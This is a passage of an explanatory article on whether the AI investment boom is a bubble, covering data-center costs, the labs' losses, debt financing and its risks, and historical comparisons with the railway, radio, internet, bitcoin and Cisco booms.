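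This is compatible with Bernstein and Cummings's gap of about a trillion dollars. Suppose a company has spent $500 billion on data centers, but only $200 billion worth of them are open. With a five-year life and a 10% return, the open ones cost about $53 billion a year, which revenue of $75 billion covers. Someone who compares the $75 billion with the full $500 billion will see a large gap. When the rest open, the yearly cost rises to about $132 billion, and revenue must grow by three-quarters to cover it. Using real figures, Warren and Gildea similarly find that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, though companies can still cancel chip orders that Nvidia hasn't delivered.

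Some of the revenue behind the 143% also comes from investors, whose money pays for much of OpenAI's computing.

Optimists also point to profits. Gad Levanon, an economist who spoke to Fortune (2026), accepts that some shares may be overvalued but notes that the earnings of the largest technology companies have risen enormously along with their prices. Earnings did not rise this way in earlier bubbles. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites strategists at the broker Panmure Liberum, who found that share prices were 32.6 times average ten-year earnings at the 1929 peak and 44.2 times in 2000, while earnings were within their normal range both times.

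Earnings are weaker evidence during a spending boom, however. If a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips, Nvidia records about $40 billion of operating profit immediately, while the cloud company spreads the cost over six years and records only $10 billion of it in the first. Together the two companies report $30 billion more profit that year, before anyone has paid to use the chips. If nobody ever does, they will have lost a combined $20 billion by the end of the sixth year.

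Another reply is that Amazon and Uber lost money for years before they succeeded. Bernstein and Cummings answer that the AI labs' losses are much larger. In 2025, OpenAI lost about $1.60 and Anthropic about $1.76 for each dollar of revenue. Both rates were more than twice Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. The comparison is already out of date for Anthropic, which was close to breaking even by the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue.

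Bessemer Venture Partners, a technology investment firm, expects cloud computing revenue to grow from $450 billion to more than $3 trillion. That would roughly meet the requirement if it happened by 2030, but if it took until 2035, most of the chips that companies are buying today would have worn out first. Cummings thinks AI will eventually bring in trillions of dollars of profit, but too late to justify the present investment. Electric power also spread slowly. It supplied 5% of the mechanical power in American industry in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%.

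### Why it matters that the money is borrowed

Lenders share the losses if the revenue comes late. Suppose a data center costs $100 million, and the owners put in $20 million and borrow the rest. If its value falls to $70 million, the owners lose their $20 million and the lenders lose $10 million. If the owners had paid the whole cost themselves, they would have borne the full $30 million loss.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts at more than $4 trillion,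 including leases and guarantees that don't appear on their balance sheets. Together, these companies and other AI borrowers have issued about $450 billion of debt so far in 2026, according to Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026).

The Bank also says that AI investment has supported economic growth. Other markets were hardly affected when technology shares lost more than $4 trillion in one week in November. The cloud companies can repay their loans from the large profits of their other businesses, though that cushion is shrinking. Scott reports that Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more cash than it took in during a recent quarter, its first such shortfall since it went public in 2004.

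Crypto's collapse in 2022 helped bring down two American banks with many crypto customers, Silvergate and Signature, but most lenders had little money at stake. An AI bust of the same severity would probably do more damage to people who never invested in AI, because pension funds and insurers own much of the industry's debt.

### What earlier booms did to investors

A very fast rise in price is an unreliable warning of a crash. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, found 40 cases since 1926 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then crashed, falling by 40% or more within the next two years. After rises of 150 points, the chance of a crash was about 80%. On average, though, investors who bought after the price had doubled did no worse than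 the market, because some industries kept rising for a long time. Crashes were more likely when prices had become volatile and when companies were issuing a lot of new shares, as SpaceX and Anthropic did in 2026.

Other researchers start from the technology instead of the price. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which led to bubbles. Warren and Gildea draw on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. He found about 200 booms that involved building something physical, such as railways or power stations. Three in four of these ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

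The 58% figure applies only to the booms that ended badly, and only to people who bought at the very top. If a share triples from $100 to $300 and then falls by 58%, it is worth $126, so someone who bought at $100 still has a gain. The 200 booms also aren't independent, since the crash of 1929 ended the booms in both radio and aviation, and the crash of 2000 ended those in both the internet and fiber-optic cable. Records from the 1700s and 1800s probably overrepresent booms that became famous for ending badly. William Goetzmann of Yale, who has studied whole stock markets over long periods, finds that booms often lead to volatility but that markets rarely lose all their gains, according to Yale News' *Over the (very) long run, stock bubbles are rare*.

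In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business professors at the University of Maryland, studied 58 technologies to explain why some set off bubbles and others don't. They identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely, none of which concerns whether the technology works. The conditions are that nobody knows yet how the technology will make money, that investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing else, that inexperienced people can easily invest, and that a simple, exciting story persuades many people to expect the same future, as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic did for aviation in 1927. Goldfarb told *Wired* in 2025 that AI had all the hallmarks of a bubble. Cryptocurrency meets the four conditions at least as well, since every token is a bet on one thing and anyone with a phone can buy it.

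The booms differ in what happened to use after prices fell:

| Boom | Fall from the peak | Use of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds by 1850 | Passenger numbers kept rising |
| American radio, 1920s | Shares in RCA, the leading company, fell by more than 95% by 1932 | About 40% of households had a radio in 1930 and over 80% in 1940 |
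| The internet, late 1990s | The Nasdaq fell by 78% by October 2002 | About half of American adults were online in 2000 and about two-thirds in 2005 |
| Bitcoin, 2020 to 2021 | Bitcoin fell by 77% by November 2022 | 12% of American adults held or used crypto in 2021 and 7% in 2023 |

People kept using railways, radio and the internet for reasons that didn't depend on share prices. Most American crypto users were investors, and many left when prices fell, although stablecoin payments kept growing during bitcoin's latest decline.

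*Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026) places AI in a series of spending booms that includes canals, railways, electrification and fiber-optic cable. In all four earlier booms, investors put in more than the returns could justify and lost heavily, though the assets were often useful in the long run. Kedrosky thinks the AI boom is unusual because government policy, technology, real estate and easy credit are all driving it at once, and that perhaps only the railway boom compares. The crash of 2000 wiped out about $5 trillion, as Morningstar notes, but it left behind cables that later internet companies used at low cost.

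AI investors may leave less behind than investors in railways or cables did, because railway lines and cables last for decades, while AI chips last perhaps five or six years. The buildings and power connections would survive a bust, but most of the chips would be out of date before another owner could make much use of them. Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors* reports that, after adjusting for the chips' short lives, AI spending exceeds that of the American railway boom of the 1860s and 1870s. It also reports that companies that raise their capital spending quickly tend to have poor share returns afterwards, in booms and busts alike.

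Even a company that supplies a useful technology can be a bad investment at too high a price. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. Its customers needed its products, and its yearly revenue tripled over the next 25 years, but its share price did not return to its 2000 peak until December 2025.
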